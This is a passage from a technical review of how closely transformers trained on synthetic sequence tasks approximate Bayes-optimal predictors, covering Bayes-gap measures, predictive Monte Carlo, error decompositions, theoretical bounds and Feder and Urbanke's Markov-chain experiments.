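which is negative whenever the model's forecast has a smaller divergence from the actual frequencies than the Bayesian forecast does. Suppose every test coin has a bias of 0.9. After two heads, the model that forecasts 0.90 beats the Bayesian predictor by 0.105 bits. If every test coin is fair, the model that forecasts 0.70 beats it by 0.082 bits. Neither model knows anything about the test coins. Its error simply happens to be in the right direction.

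In one of their tests that hold some parameters constant, Feder and Urbanke report a gap smaller than 0.0052 bits in absolute value at 256 and 1,024 tokens. A gap near zero is weaker evidence of Bayesian forecasting in such a test than on data from the whole prior, because positive and negative differences can cancel when parameters are held constant.

A deployed network often faces tasks from a different prior. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) splits a network's excess loss in that situation, measured against the true data distribution. Let λ be the share of the test prior that falls on tasks the training prior covers. On that share, the excess loss is the sum of three parts:

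- the network's Bayes gap under the training prior;
- the Bayesian predictor's own regret under the training prior;
- the change in the network's average excess loss when the test gives those same tasks different weights.

The first two are never negative, but the third can be, for example when the test favors easy tasks. The remaining share, 1 − λ, adds two more loss terms, one that depends only on the two priors and one that depends on the network.

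A researcher can still calculate the divergence from p to q on unfamiliar prompts, and it is still never negative. But there it measures how differently the model and the Bayesian predictor behave, and no longer equals the model's excess loss over that predictor. Researchers who report distance from Bayes outside the training distribution need to specify which quantity they mean.

### What an average hides

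Suppose a model matches the Bayes-optimal predictor except on one prompt in a thousand, where it loses 5 bits by giving probability 1/32 to a token that was certain to come next. Its Bayes gap is 0.005 bits. A second model, which forecasts 0.713 whenever the Bayesian forecast is 0.75, has the same gap, but none of its forecasts is off by more than four percentage points.

The gap limits how common large errors can be. Since no prompt contributes a negative amount to it, a gap of 0.005 bits means that at most one prompt in 200 can have an excess loss of one bit or more, and at most one in 1,000 can have 5 bits or more. But this limit applies only to prompts from the training distribution. If the first model's bad prompt becomes one in ten after deployment, the model's average loss rises to 0.5 bits above the Bayesian predictor's, even though its weights haven't changed. Testing may miss the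 problem beforehand, because a random sample of 1,000 training-distribution prompts has about a 37% chance of containing no bad prompt.

Averaging over positions can also hide errors. On the task with hidden pairs of symbols, the gap of Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer networks was 0.022 to 0.025 bits after 256 tokens, roughly ten times as large as after 1,024. They suggest that intermediate lengths are the hardest to imitate because the forecast there depends on weighting many hypotheses precisely. Earlier in the sequence the posterior is still close to the prior, and later it has concentrated on an answer. Some of their smaller networks also had their largest gaps at intermediate lengths, such as 32 or 128 tokens.

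*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* uses as its main measure the average absolute difference between the entropy of the model's forecast and that of the Bayesian forecast. This difference is easy to interpret in bits, but it compares only uncertainty, so it can be zero even when the forecasts differ. For example, if a model forecasts a 0.25 probability of heads after two heads, its forecast has the same entropy as the Bayesian forecast of 0.75, but the KL divergence between them is 0.79 bits. The paper therefore also reports the KL divergence and the total variation distance.

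### Relative distance between two reference predictors

When training uses a limited set of tasks, the Bayes gap measures distance only from the memorizing predictor, whose prior covers just that set. A large gap could mean that the network predicts badly, or that it has adopted the generalizing predictor's wider prior. Wurgaft and colleagues distinguish these cases with a relative distance. For a transformer T, generalizing predictor G and memorizing predictor M, they define

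$$d_{\mathrm{rel}}=\frac12\left(1+\frac{d(T,G)-d(T,M)}{d(G,M)}\right),$$

where d is either a symmetrized KL divergence or the ordinary Euclidean distance between predictions. The value is 0 if the transformer matches G exactly and 1 if it matches M. For example, let d be the difference in the forecast probability of heads, and suppose that G forecasts 0.6 and M forecasts 0.8. A transformer that forecasts 0.65 is 0.05 from G and 0.15 from M, so its relative distance is 0.25.

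Relative distance does not show how far the transformer is from both predictors. In the same example, a transformer that forecasts 0.3 has a relative distance of 0, as it would if it matched G. With more than two outcomes, a value of 0.5 is also ambiguous. Suppose G gives three colors of ball the probabilities (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), and M gives them (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The average of the two forecasts is as far from G as from M, so its relative distance is 0.5. The forecast (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) also has a relative distance of 0.5, although it resembles neither G's forecast nor M's.

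A small error by the transformer can also change the relative distance a lot when there are very many training tasks, because the two predictors then give nearly the same forecasts and the denominator, d(G,M), is close to zero.

Wurgaft and colleagues report absolute distances alongside the relative ones, which deals with the first problem. They also acknowledge that they chose settings where two predictors explain most of the behavior. Very early in training, other simple strategies, such as always predicting the average, fit the network's behavior better. Earlier work on Markov chains found four competing predictors. The network's relative distance to two of the four could look orderly even while its behavior matched a third.

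### Equal forecasts from different posteriors

Even when forecasts match exactly, the posterior can remain uncertain. In the two-coefficient regression from Aswadi and colleagues, two different priors give posteriors with the same mean. The single observation has input (1, 1) and output 1, so the coefficients must lie close to the line where they sum to 1. A Gaussian prior spreads the posterior smoothly along that line. A spike-and-slab prior gives extra probability to coefficients of zero, so its posterior favors solutions near (1, 0) and (0, 1) over those between them.

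For the new input (1, −1), the output is the first coefficient minus the second, so the single peak is at zero and the two peaks are near 1 and −1. Many regression experiments train the network with squared error, so it outputs only the average, which is zero in both cases.

Comparing whole forecast distributions solves the problem in this example but not for coins, because the forecast of one flip is a single probability that depends only on the posterior mean. After two heads, a predictor with a uniform prior forecasts heads with probability 0.75, and so does a predictor that is certain the coin's bias is 0.75. One forecast can't reveal that only the first predictor is unsure about the coin. *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (2025) argues more generally that one-step predictions cannot separate uncertainty about the task, which more data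 would reduce, from noise, which would remain.

Forecasts of several flips can distinguish the two predictors. The uncertain predictor gives a probability of 0.60 to two more heads in a row, because a first head would raise its forecast for the second. The certain predictor gives 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) builds on the idea, which goes back to de Finetti, that uncertainty about a latent task is uncertainty about data that have not arrived yet. On this view, a model's generated continuations can stand in for samples from its posterior.

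### Predictive Monte Carlo

Aswadi and colleagues apply the idea to trained transformers with a method called predictive Monte Carlo. It needs no access to the network's weights or internal activity:

1. Give the network a prompt, or an empty prompt to recover its prior.
2. Draw the next token at random from the network's forecast, append it to the sequence, and repeat for a fixed number of steps. The result is called a rollout.
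3. Estimate the latent task from the completed sequence, including the prompt. For a coin, the estimate is the share of heads.
4. Repeat from the same prompt many times, and treat the estimates as samples from the network's posterior.

The method works because each generated token becomes evidence for the next forecast. If a rollout starts with several heads, the network raises its forecast of heads, and the share of heads tends to settle at a high value. Another rollout from the same prompt may settle at a low value. For an exact Bayesian predictor of an exchangeable sequence, the long-run shares across rollouts follow the posterior distribution.

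Rollouts have to stop at some point, and in the coin experiment they stopped after 450 flips. After seeing 5 heads in 32 flips, an exact Bayesian predictor whose rollouts stopped at the same point would produce estimates with a standard deviation of 0.062, compared with 0.064 for the true posterior. Stopping early therefore causes little error for the coin, but it causes more when rollouts are short or the latent task has many parameters.

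The main experiments cover three families of tasks:

| Family | Latent task | Estimate from the completed sequence | Prompt, then rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls and urns | Probabilities of 12 types of ball | Share of each type | 16 draws, then 239 |
| Linear regression | 8 coefficients | Least-squares fit | 8 input–output pairs, then 56 |
| Markov chains | 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities | Smoothed share of each transition | 8 tokens, then 400 |

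In regression, a program draws each new input at random and the network supplies only the output. The network therefore has to predict a full distribution over outputs, so Aswadi and colleagues divided the range from −10 to 10 into 256 intervals and trained on log loss instead of squared error.

For each family, they drew a set of tasks from a wide prior, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from those tasks alone, and repeated this for different numbers of tasks. They then compared the recovered samples with the memorizing and generalizing posteriors. Their main measure, the squared energy distance, is

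$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|U-V\|-\mathbb{E}\|U-U'\|-\mathbb{E}\|V-V'\|,$$

where U and U′ are independent samples from the recovered distribution, and V and V′ are independent samples from the reference. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Unlike a comparison of means, it would detect the difference between the one-peaked and two-peaked posteriors in the regression example.

### What the rollouts recovered

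Networks trained on few tasks learned the prior they were trained on. Rollouts from an empty prompt, in networks trained on eight urns, eight regression vectors or four Markov chains, reproduced the distribution of those tasks and not the wide prior the tasks were drawn from. On prompts from the training tasks, the recovered posteriors also matched the memorizing posterior.

The match was looser for Markov chains, where the latent task has 90 free parameters. That network had about 100,000 weights, roughly as many as the urn network, whose task has only 11 free parameters. The Bayesian reference was also slightly wrong because, for mathematical convenience, it ignored the information in the first of only eight tokens in the prompt.

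As the number of training tasks grew, the recovered posteriors moved away from the memorizing posterior and toward the generalizing one in all three families. At intermediate numbers of tasks, networks first came close to the generalizing posterior, then shifted to the memorizing one as training continued. Earlier studies had found both patterns by comparing forecasts, and the rollouts indicate that the patterns also hold for the implied distribution over tasks. Aswadi and colleagues show the second pattern for only one number of tasks per family, chosen because the effect was strongest there. They trained each network from a single random seed.

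The two kinds of measurement disagreed only in the urn experiment, where the shift toward the generalizing predictor appeared in the recovered posterior but not in the forecasts over the 16-draw prompts. Aswadi and colleagues note that the network behaves more like the memorizing predictor early in a sequence. A rollout runs to 255 draws, so it also reflects forecasts at much later positions. The disagreement may therefore come partly from the different sequence lengths used by the two methods, and not only from information missing from the forecasts.

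The results on unfamiliar prompts were more puzzling. When networks trained on few tasks were given data from an urn or a Markov chain outside the training set, they still produced a posterior similar to the memorizing one, as if the data came from a training task. In regression, when a network trained on eight vectors was given a prompt from a new vector, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorizing nor the generalizing posterior.

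The KL identity suggests one reason why regression might differ. Each training vector would mispredict a typical new vector's outputs by several times the noise level, so a prompt like this would almost never occur in training, whereas a short series of draws from a new urn is far less unusual. Training puts almost no weight on the network's forecasts for the regression prompt, so two networks with equally small Bayes gaps could respond to it quite differently.

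### Whether the samples form a posterior

A failure of the method could also explain the regression result. The recovered samples represent a posterior only if the network's distribution over sequences is exchangeable, or becomes so as the rollout gets longer. For Markov chains, the distribution must instead depend only on the first token and the transition counts, and every token must keep recurring. The exact Bayesian predictors meet these conditions by construction, but a trained network meets them only approximately.

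Statisticians have identified several weaker conditions that suffice in the exchangeable case. One is that the forecasts form a martingale, meaning that the expected next forecast, according to the network's own probabilities, equals the current one. The Bayesian coin rule has this property. After 5 heads in 32 flips, it forecasts 6/34. The next forecast will be 7/35 with probability 6/34 and 6/35 with probability 28/34, which averages to 6/34. If a network's forecasts drift upward during its own rollouts, the estimates mix that drift with real uncertainty about the coin. Even weaker conditions allow some drift, provided it shrinks quickly enough.

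Aswadi and colleagues did not verify any of these conditions for their networks. The evidence they review on other transformers is mixed. Language models and TabPFN, a prior-data fitted network for small tables of data, both fail the martingale condition. They report that *TabMGP* found TabPFN also violates a weaker condition, although the uncertainty intervals from TabPFN's rollouts still contained the true values about as often as they should. Tests of TabPFN on another weak condition needed so many samples that they were inconclusive. A small transformer trained on coin flips gave positive results for a relaxed version of that condition. Nobody has worked out comparable weaker conditions for Markov chains.

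This uncertainty matters less where the recovered samples match a known posterior, because the match itself is evidence that the method worked, whichever condition holds. On the unfamiliar regression prompts, the samples match neither reference posterior. The network may have formed a different posterior, or its forecasts may not correspond to any posterior. Aswadi and colleagues don't know which is true, and there is no practical test yet that could settle it.

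## What theory says about limited capacity, data and training

A measured Bayes gap shows how large a network's shortfall is but not its cause, which may be limited capacity, limited data or incomplete training. The cause matters for explanation because longer training would correct the errors of a network whose training stopped early, but not those caused by having too few layers.

### Three sources of error

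Write G(q) for the Bayes gap of the network q that training produced. Let q* be the predictor with the smallest gap among all those the architecture can represent, and let q̂ be the representable predictor with the lowest average loss on the actual training sequences. Then

$$G(q)=\underbrace{G(q^*)}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{G(\hat q)-G(q^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{G(q)-G(\hat q)}_{\text{optimization error}}.$$

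Approximation error comes from limited capacity. Estimation error comes from limited data, because a finite training set contains chance patterns, such as more heads than expected, that q̂ fits as if they were real. Optimization error comes from imperfect training, and it can be negative because if training stops early, the network may not have fitted the chance patterns yet.

A coin predictor can show all three. Suppose it forecasts flip 33 by looking up the number of heads so far in a table with 33 entries, one for each count from 0 to 32. With the right entries, the table reproduces the Bayesian rule exactly, so the approximation error is zero. But the predictor must estimate each entry from the training sequences with that count. If it applies the add-one rule to them, the estimation error is about 0.13 bits with 100 training sequences and about 0.002 bits with 10,000.

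A smaller table, with nine entries for the number of heads in the last eight flips, has an approximation error of 0.046 bits because it ignores earlier flips. Its entries are easier to estimate, so with 100 sequences its total gap is about 0.10 bits, smaller than the larger table's. With 10,000 sequences its gap is about 0.05 bits, while the larger table's is about 0.002. If gradient steps fill the larger table, starting every entry at one half, and training stops when each entry has moved halfway to its target, that adds an optimization error of about 0.08 bits, even with unlimited data.

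### How to isolate each source

A researcher can isolate estimation error by varying the number of distinct training sequences while holding the architecture and the number of training steps fixed. They can isolate optimization error by keeping the architecture and sequences fixed and changing only the training procedure, by using more steps, a different learning rate or a different random initialization. If any of these changes to the procedure lowers the training loss, the original run had not reached q̂.

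Approximation error is harder to isolate because it concerns the best possible weights, which nobody has. The error of any set of weights, whether trained or constructed by hand, is an upper bound on it. The natural test is to enlarge the architecture and repeat the same training, but a larger network may also be easier or harder to train.

Many experiments do not separate the effects of limited capacity, data and training. When every training step uses fresh sequences, a longer run increases both data and optimization. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that two of their comparisons between small and large networks changed size, amount of training and learning-rate schedule at once.

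They also suggest using the shape of the learning curve to tell the sources apart. A randomly initialized architecture can be treated as a prior over predictors, and a target's complexity is the negative logarithm of the prior probability of landing close to it. If the architecture can represent the Bayes-optimal predictor, the remaining gap should be roughly that complexity divided by the total number of training tokens, so doubling the data should halve the gap. If the architecture cannot represent that predictor, the gap should level off. On the task with hidden pairs of symbols, the gap nearly leveled off for two-layer networks but kept shrinking for eight-layer networks. For transformers this test is a heuristic, because nobody can compute the complexity, and the gap would also level off if training had settled on poor weights.

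### Approximation and amortization gaps

An older split, for a different kind of network, uses similar names for different quantities. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) studies models that learn to generate images from a hidden code. An encoder network takes in an image and outputs an approximate posterior over codes, usually a Gaussian with independent coordinates. The true posterior may have a different shape, and the encoder may not output even the best Gaussian of this kind.

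Write q for the encoder's output on an image, q° for the best Gaussian for that image, and p for the true posterior. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q^\circ\|\,p)}_{\text{approximation gap}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)-\mathrm{KL}(q^\circ\|\,p)}_{\text{amortization gap}}.$$

Cremer and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each image separately, without the encoder, to isolate the error caused by using one encoder for every image. The table gives their results on training images in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

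| Images | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, reduced to 3 bits per pixel) | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The harder the images, the larger the share due to amortization. A larger encoder reduced the amortization gap on Fashion-MNIST to 3.09 nats.

*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends a richer family of distributions to reduce the approximation gap and better optimization for each data point to reduce the amortization gap. In practice, a richer family can also reduce the amortization gap. Cremer and colleagues froze a trained image generator and attached new encoders with no hidden layers. With Gaussian outputs, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats and the approximation gap was 1.91. With a more flexible family, they fell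 to 12.86 and 0.43, so most of the improvement was in the amortization gap. The flexible family has its own trainable layers, which add capacity to the encoder.

A transformer that predicts coin flips or a small alphabet can output any distribution over the next token. The best output for each prompt is therefore the posterior predictive, so the approximation gap in Cremer and colleagues' sense is zero and the whole Bayes gap is an amortization gap. Limited layers, limited data and incomplete training all contribute to the amortization gap. A network restricted to Gaussian outputs would also have an approximation gap whenever the correct forecast has two peaks.

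An autoencoder's target can also change during training, because the generator is trained alongside the encoder and the generator's true posterior can shift to fit the approximation. On MNIST, the best Gaussian was 1.43 nats from the true posterior in a model trained with Gaussian outputs, but 24.6 nats away in a model trained with the flexible family. In a controlled transformer experiment, the program that generates the data fixes the posterior predictive, so training the transformer cannot change it.

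A tradeoff between capacity and data appears in both literatures. Cremer and colleagues' larger encoder overfitted and did worse on new images than the flexible family. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) recommends limiting the encoder's capacity, for the same reason that the nine-entry coin table does better when data are scarce.

### An upper bound on the Bayes gap

Wakayama and Suzuki derived an explicit bound for in-context regression with squared loss. For a simplified transformer trained on N prompts of p examples each,

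$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Bayes gap}]\;\lesssim\;\underbrace{m^{-2\alpha/d}}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N}_{\text{estimation}},$$

where ≲ hides constants and logarithmic factors. Here m is the number of features the network computes from each example, d is the number of input dimensions plus one, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the Bayesian prediction changes when the examples change.

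In this network, an encoder turns each example into m nonnegative features that sum to one. The network averages these features over all examples, and a decoder combines the average with the new input to make a prediction. In the proof, the features work like histogram bins with soft edges. More bins describe the data more finely, which lowers the approximation term, but they also give the network more to estimate, which raises the middle term.

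The approximation term shrinks slowly in high dimensions. With five-dimensional inputs, as in Wakayama and Suzuki's experiments, d is 6. Even in the smoothest case, α = 1, the term is m^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many features. Choosing m to balance the terms makes the bound fall as (pN)^(−1/4) + 1/N, and halving the first term then takes 16 times as many training examples.

The final term depends only on the number of prompts. Each prompt supplies one latent task no matter how many examples it contains, so longer prompts cannot fully substitute for more prompts.

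The bound has no optimization term, because it applies to the weights with the lowest possible training loss. It also assumes that inputs and functions are bounded and that a small change to one of k examples moves the Bayesian prediction by an amount that shrinks as 1/k. The most important restriction is uniform attention, which gives every example equal weight in the average. The proof does not cover standard transformers, where the attention weights depend on the whole prompt.

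Wakayama and Suzuki therefore tested the trends on a standard 12-layer GPT-2 architecture. They varied N from 128 to 8,192 and trained for 10,000 steps of 64 prompts in every run, so the smallest training set was reused about 5,000 times. This setup is close to the ideal test of estimation error. The gap generally fell as N or p rose. A curve that depended on both N and p in the same way as the bound accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, compared with 3% for a curve in N alone and under 2% for one in p alone.

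The single-variable curves were weak alternatives because the pooled data varied in both quantities. Changing p also changed the length of the test prompts, so the effect of p does not come only from more training data. Wakayama and Suzuki treat the fit as support for the general form of the bound, not for its exact exponents or constants.

### Whether a shrinking bound explains a deviation

The bound helps to explain why the average gap falls as training data grow, but not why a network makes one error instead of another. After two heads, forecasts of 0.70 and 0.80 are equally far from the Bayesian 0.75, so a limit on squared distance that permits one also permits the other. An upper bound is also consistent with no error. The short-memory coin predictor's eight-flip limit, by contrast, determines both the size and the direction of its errors.

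A second theorem from Wakayama and Suzuki covers the case where the distribution of inputs shifts between training and testing while the tasks stay the same. The Bayes gap then changes by at most a constant times a measure of distance between the two distributions of prompts. This theorem has the same limitation, because it bounds the change in the gap without predicting which forecasts will get worse.

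The main bound cannot help explain order effects. The simplified transformer averages with equal weights, so it gives the same prediction for every ordering of the examples and cannot show the sensitivity to order that language models do.

A more general result in the same paper does apply to order effects, whatever the architecture. When the order of the examples carries no information, replacing a predictor with its average over all orderings never raises its expected squared loss. For example, if two orderings give forecasts of 0.42 and 0.58 and the Bayesian forecast is 0.5, their average matches it exactly. Researchers can use this to measure how much of a network's gap from the Bayesian predictor comes from sensitivity to order. The result does not explain why that sensitivity remains after training, and the explanation has to come from the architecture or the training process.

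### The cost of long prompts

Joo and Klabjan (2025), in *Technical Debt in In-Context Learning*, related the gap to the number of examples a network needs to reach a given accuracy. For each prompt, they picked a maximum frequency from 1 to 10 and built the latent task, a weighted sum of a constant and the sine and cosine waves up to that frequency, with weights drawn from a Gaussian. Each example paired a random input between −5 and 5 with the function's value plus noise.

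A separate 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer was trained for each of nine combinations of noise level and weight size. Training ran for a million steps, with 64 prompts per step. The training prompts had up to 50 examples, and the test prompts had up to 100.

The Bayes-optimal predictor for this task is Bayesian model averaging. It fits a regression for each of the ten possible maximum frequencies, with a penalty on large weights that matches the prior, and averages their predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its frequency. Early in a prompt, several frequencies remain plausible, so several regressions contribute substantially to the average.

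To set the accuracy targets, Joo and Klabjan ranked the errors that the transformer achieved at different prompt lengths, from worst to best. For each target they divided the number of examples the transformer needed by the number the Bayesian predictor needed, and averaged this ratio over the nine settings:

| Accuracy target, as a position in the ranking | Ratio of examples needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 30% | at most 1.1 |
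| 70% | about 1.2 |
| 99% | about 1.45 |

Reaching the 30% target took about 19 examples on average, so the transformer was close to optimal on short prompts. At the strictest target, it needed almost 50% more examples than the Bayesian predictor.

They also compared the transformer with three statistical methods that need less computation because each picks a single maximum frequency instead of averaging over all ten. For targets up to 30%, the transformer matched or beat all three in every setting. For targets of 80% and above, it failed to reach the target in about a fifth of the settings, even with three times as many examples as the best method needed. As examples accumulated, the squared distance to the Bayesian predictor shrank toward zero for two of these methods, but for the transformer it stopped shrinking after a few examples.

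Part of the inefficiency may come from prompts longer than those in training. The training length of 50 corresponds to a target of about 60%, so the 70% and 99% targets mostly required longer prompts. Joo and Klabjan reply that in most settings the error curve has no visible break at 50 examples, and that the inefficiency begins before that point. Both observations are fair, but the ratio at the training length was only about 1.1 to 1.2, and most of the rise to 1.45 happened at prompt lengths that the training loss did not cover.

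### Why a persistent gap costs ever more examples

Joo and Klabjan explain the pattern with a theorem. After t examples, the network's avoidable loss is the sum of the Bayes-optimal predictor's regret, B(t), and the Bayes gap at t. B(t) falls as examples accumulate, but the theorem assumes that beyond some number of examples the Bayes gap never drops below a constant Δ.

Let n be the number of examples with which the Bayes-optimal predictor first reaches a target loss. The network then needs at least k more, where k is the smallest number for which

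$$B(n-1)-B(n+k)>\Delta.$$

The extra examples have to lower the Bayesian regret by enough to offset the gap Δ. Later examples usually add less information than earlier ones, so offsetting the same Δ takes more extra examples as the target gets stricter.

Suppose the Bayesian predictor's loss after t examples is B(t) = 1/t, and the network's loss is always 0.01 higher. To reach a loss of 0.02, the Bayesian predictor needs 50 examples. The network needs 100, because 1/t must fall to 0.01. The theorem guarantees that the network needs at least 47 extra examples, which is close to the true 50.

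| Target loss | Bayes-optimal predictor | Network with a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 10 examples | 10 examples |
| 0.05 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.03 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.011 | 91 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | never |

The network's loss approaches 0.01 but never reaches it. If the Bayesian regret fell more slowly, as one over the square root of t, reaching a loss of 0.02 would take 2,500 examples without the 0.01 gap and 10,000 with it.

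By a companion theorem, the number of extra examples can stay constant as the target tightens only if either the gap at every length is no larger than the improvement from one more example, or the value of further examples hardly declines. Joo and Klabjan consider both conditions unlikely in practice.

This explains a particular behavior better than the general upper bound does. Calculating the 100 examples requires both the falling curve 1/t, which describes the Bayesian ideal, and the constant 0.01, which is the network's shortfall from that ideal. If the experiment followed the 1/t curve, the measured ratio of 1.45 would mean that the shortfall made up about 31% of the avoidable loss at the strictest target.

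### Whether the inefficiency is intrinsic

Joo and Klabjan conclude that diminishing efficiency is intrinsic to in-context learning. The theorem shows only that any network with a persistent gap becomes inefficient at strict targets. It doesn't show that every network must have such a gap, or that better networks cannot shrink the gap below some minimum size.

Their own scaling tests, in one of the nine settings, suggest that the gap can shrink. Larger networks had smaller gaps, and the training loss fell from 1.36 at half the standard size to 0.90 at three times the standard size. Training on prompts of 100 or 200 examples also reduced the gap, especially on long prompts. The training loss fell from 1.06 with 50 examples to 0.34 with 200, but this overstates the improvement because longer prompts include more late positions, where prediction is easier. In every case, the gap still did not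 approach zero as the prompt grew.

Even so, a smaller gap makes a large practical difference. In the 1/t example, cutting the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the number of examples needed to reach a target of 0.02 from 100 to 53. A target of 0.01, which was unreachable with the larger gap, now takes 112 examples.

Joo and Klabjan argue that such reductions would take impractical amounts of data or computation, because loss tends to fall only as a small power of either. The amount needed depends on the power. If it is −1/4, as in Wakayama and Suzuki's example, a tenfold reduction takes 10,000 times as much data. If it is −1, as Feder and Urbanke expect for a sufficiently large network, the same reduction takes ten times as much.

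The plateau's cause is also unknown. The scaling tests varied network size and prompt length, but not the number of training steps or the learning rate, which stayed constant throughout each run. A constant learning rate can keep the weights fluctuating around a good solution, so some of the gap could be optimization error.

The gap also doesn't have to persist within the trained length. In Feder and Urbanke's hidden-pairs task, it shrank sharply between 256 and 1,024 tokens. A persistent gap is more plausible for prompts much longer than any in training. Joo and Klabjan's networks deteriorated sharply beyond about twice the training length.

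## Experiments in which the Bayes-optimal predictor forecasts the model's behavior

A network with a lasting gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor, like those of Joo and Klabjan, may still behave in most respects as that predictor would. A small gap, in turn, is only weak evidence that the predictor explains anything else about a network, because by the KL identity, training pushes the network toward the Bayes-optimal predictor on its training distribution. A harder test is to calculate from the predictor how a network should respond in a situation where its average loss does not reveal the response, and then to measure that response. Feder and Urbanke ran four tests of this kind, and their results are the best evidence for the Bayesian explanation.

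### Six sources of training data

All of Feder and Urbanke's sources except the coins are Markov chains. Each token in a Markov chain has a transition row, which lists the probabilities of the tokens that can follow it. To generate a row, they multiply L random probability lists entry by entry and rescale the result to sum to one. They call L the depth. At depth 0 a row is uniform, and at greater depths most of its probability falls on a few tokens.

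| Source | What all sequences share | What each sequence draws afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The prior over biases | The bias |
| Known pairs | The key that matches 64 labels to pairs of symbols | Two 8 × 8 transition tables, one for each symbol in the pair, and their depths |
| Hidden pairs | The fact that 16 labels stand for pairs | The key and the two transition tables |
| Unrelated rows | The prior over depths | One depth and 64 separate rows |
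| Related rows | The fact that every row is a reshaped copy of one list of token frequencies | That list, one depth and 64 rows |
| Mixture | The three families with 64 tokens | The family and its parameters |

A predictor with the shared structure built in needs far less data. Given the pairs, it has to estimate two 8 × 8 tables, with 112 free parameters in total, instead of one 64 × 64 table with 4,032.

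The Bayesian predictor is given the middle column of the table and infers the right-hand one. Feder and Urbanke compute its forecast without using any transformer's output. They average the probability of the whole sequence over all possible parameters, once with the next token and once without it, and take the ratio. For a row of depth 1 over d tokens, if the current token has already had k successors and m of them were token b, the forecast for b is (m + 1)/(k + d). Deeper rows require a numerical integral. For hidden pairs, a program applies the depth-1 rule to both symbols under every possible key and weights each key by how well it explains the sequence so far. Related rows have no practical exact formula for long sequences, so the program samples possible parameters, and Feder and Urbanke report an average only if its numerical error is below about 0.003 bits.

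### How much capacity the match requires

Two-layer transformers came close to the Bayesian predictor on coins and on known pairs, where the gap after 1,024 tokens was 0.004 to 0.009 bits. Hidden pairs were much harder. The table shows each predictor's regret after 1,024 tokens relative to a predictor that knows the key and the transition tables.

| Predictor | Training sequences | Regret in two runs (bits) |
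|---|---|---|
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | none | 0.124 |
| 2 layers | 6.4 million | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| 2 layers | 25.6 million | 0.128 and 0.120 |
| 4 layers | 6.4 million | 0.109 and 0.075 |
| 4 layers | 25.6 million | 0.107 and 0.056 |
| 8 layers | 25.6 million | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayes-optimal predictor | none | 0.038 |

The predictor in the top row treats the 16 labels as an ordinary Markov chain. The two-layer networks' regret ended up close to this predictor's, even with four times as much training data. A Bayesian predictor that assumes the wrong, simpler family therefore estimates their loss better than the true optimum does, but a similar loss does not prove that the forecasts are similar.

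The four-layer results are hard to explain by the Bayes-optimal predictor. Two networks with the same architecture and amount of training, differing only in random seed, finished with regrets of 0.107 and 0.056 bits. The Bayes-optimal predictor and the capacity were the same for both networks, so neither can account for the nearly twofold difference.

### Predictions beyond the learning curve

The scrambled-label test by Feder and Urbanke, described earlier, breaks the key that networks learned from known pairs. A Bayesian predictor that keeps the old key can learn how each symbol depends on its own predecessor, and nothing more. Let A and B be the two symbols at one step and A′ and B′ the symbols at the next. As the sequence gets longer, the predictor's extra loss per token tends toward

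$$H(A'\mid A)+H(B'\mid B)-H(A',B'\mid A,B),$$

where H is the entropy, in bits, of the symbols before the bar once those after it are known. For sources of depth 4, this limit averages the 2.237 bits mentioned earlier, against the two-layer transformer's measured 2.309. The Bayesian predictor had not quite reached the limit either. Its regret after 1,024 tokens was 2.299 bits, and the KL divergence between the two forecasts was below 0.005 bits. The network had kept an assumption that cost it more than two bits per token, as the ideal predicts.

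The test is much weaker at depth 1, although the scores are even closer there, at 1.039 bits for the Bayesian predictor and 1.040 for the transformer. The next token has an entropy of about 4.955 bits, so a forecast that gives all 64 tokens equal probability would score 6 − 4.955 = 1.045 bits. A network that had learned nothing useful about the scrambled sequences would therefore get almost the same score as the transformer. At depth 4, a uniform forecast would score about 2.89 bits, which is clearly different from 2.31.

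In another test, one or both of the transition tables switch to new ones after 256 tokens of a known-pairs sequence, without any signal. The Bayesian predictor still treats the whole sequence as coming from a single source. Its forecast for the pair is the product of its forecasts for the two symbols, so the losses add, and two new tables should raise the regret by exactly twice as much as one. After 1,024 tokens at depth 4, two new tables had raised the transformer's regret by 0.350 bits, against a predicted 0.345.

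This result is weaker evidence than it appears, because the 0.345 is twice the transformer's own extra loss after a single change, and the Bayesian account predicts only the factor of two. Feder and Urbanke also point out that any predictor that treats the two symbols separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling. The total regret is better evidence. With both tables changed, it was 0.416 bits for the transformer and 0.417 for the Bayesian predictor, so the network adapted about as slowly as a predictor that rules out change.

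The test with unseen tokens better distinguishes the Bayesian predictor from the alternatives. When a token appears for the first time, the sequence contains no example of what follows it. The successors of other tokens still help show which tokens are common if the rows are related, but if the rows are unrelated they are uninformative and the best forecast is uniform. After 64 tokens from a related-rows source of depth 1, the Bayesian predictor's loss in predicting what follows a new token was 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform forecast, and an eight-layer transformer's was 0.793 bits lower. A transformer trained on unrelated rows stayed within about 0.0005 bits of the uniform forecast.

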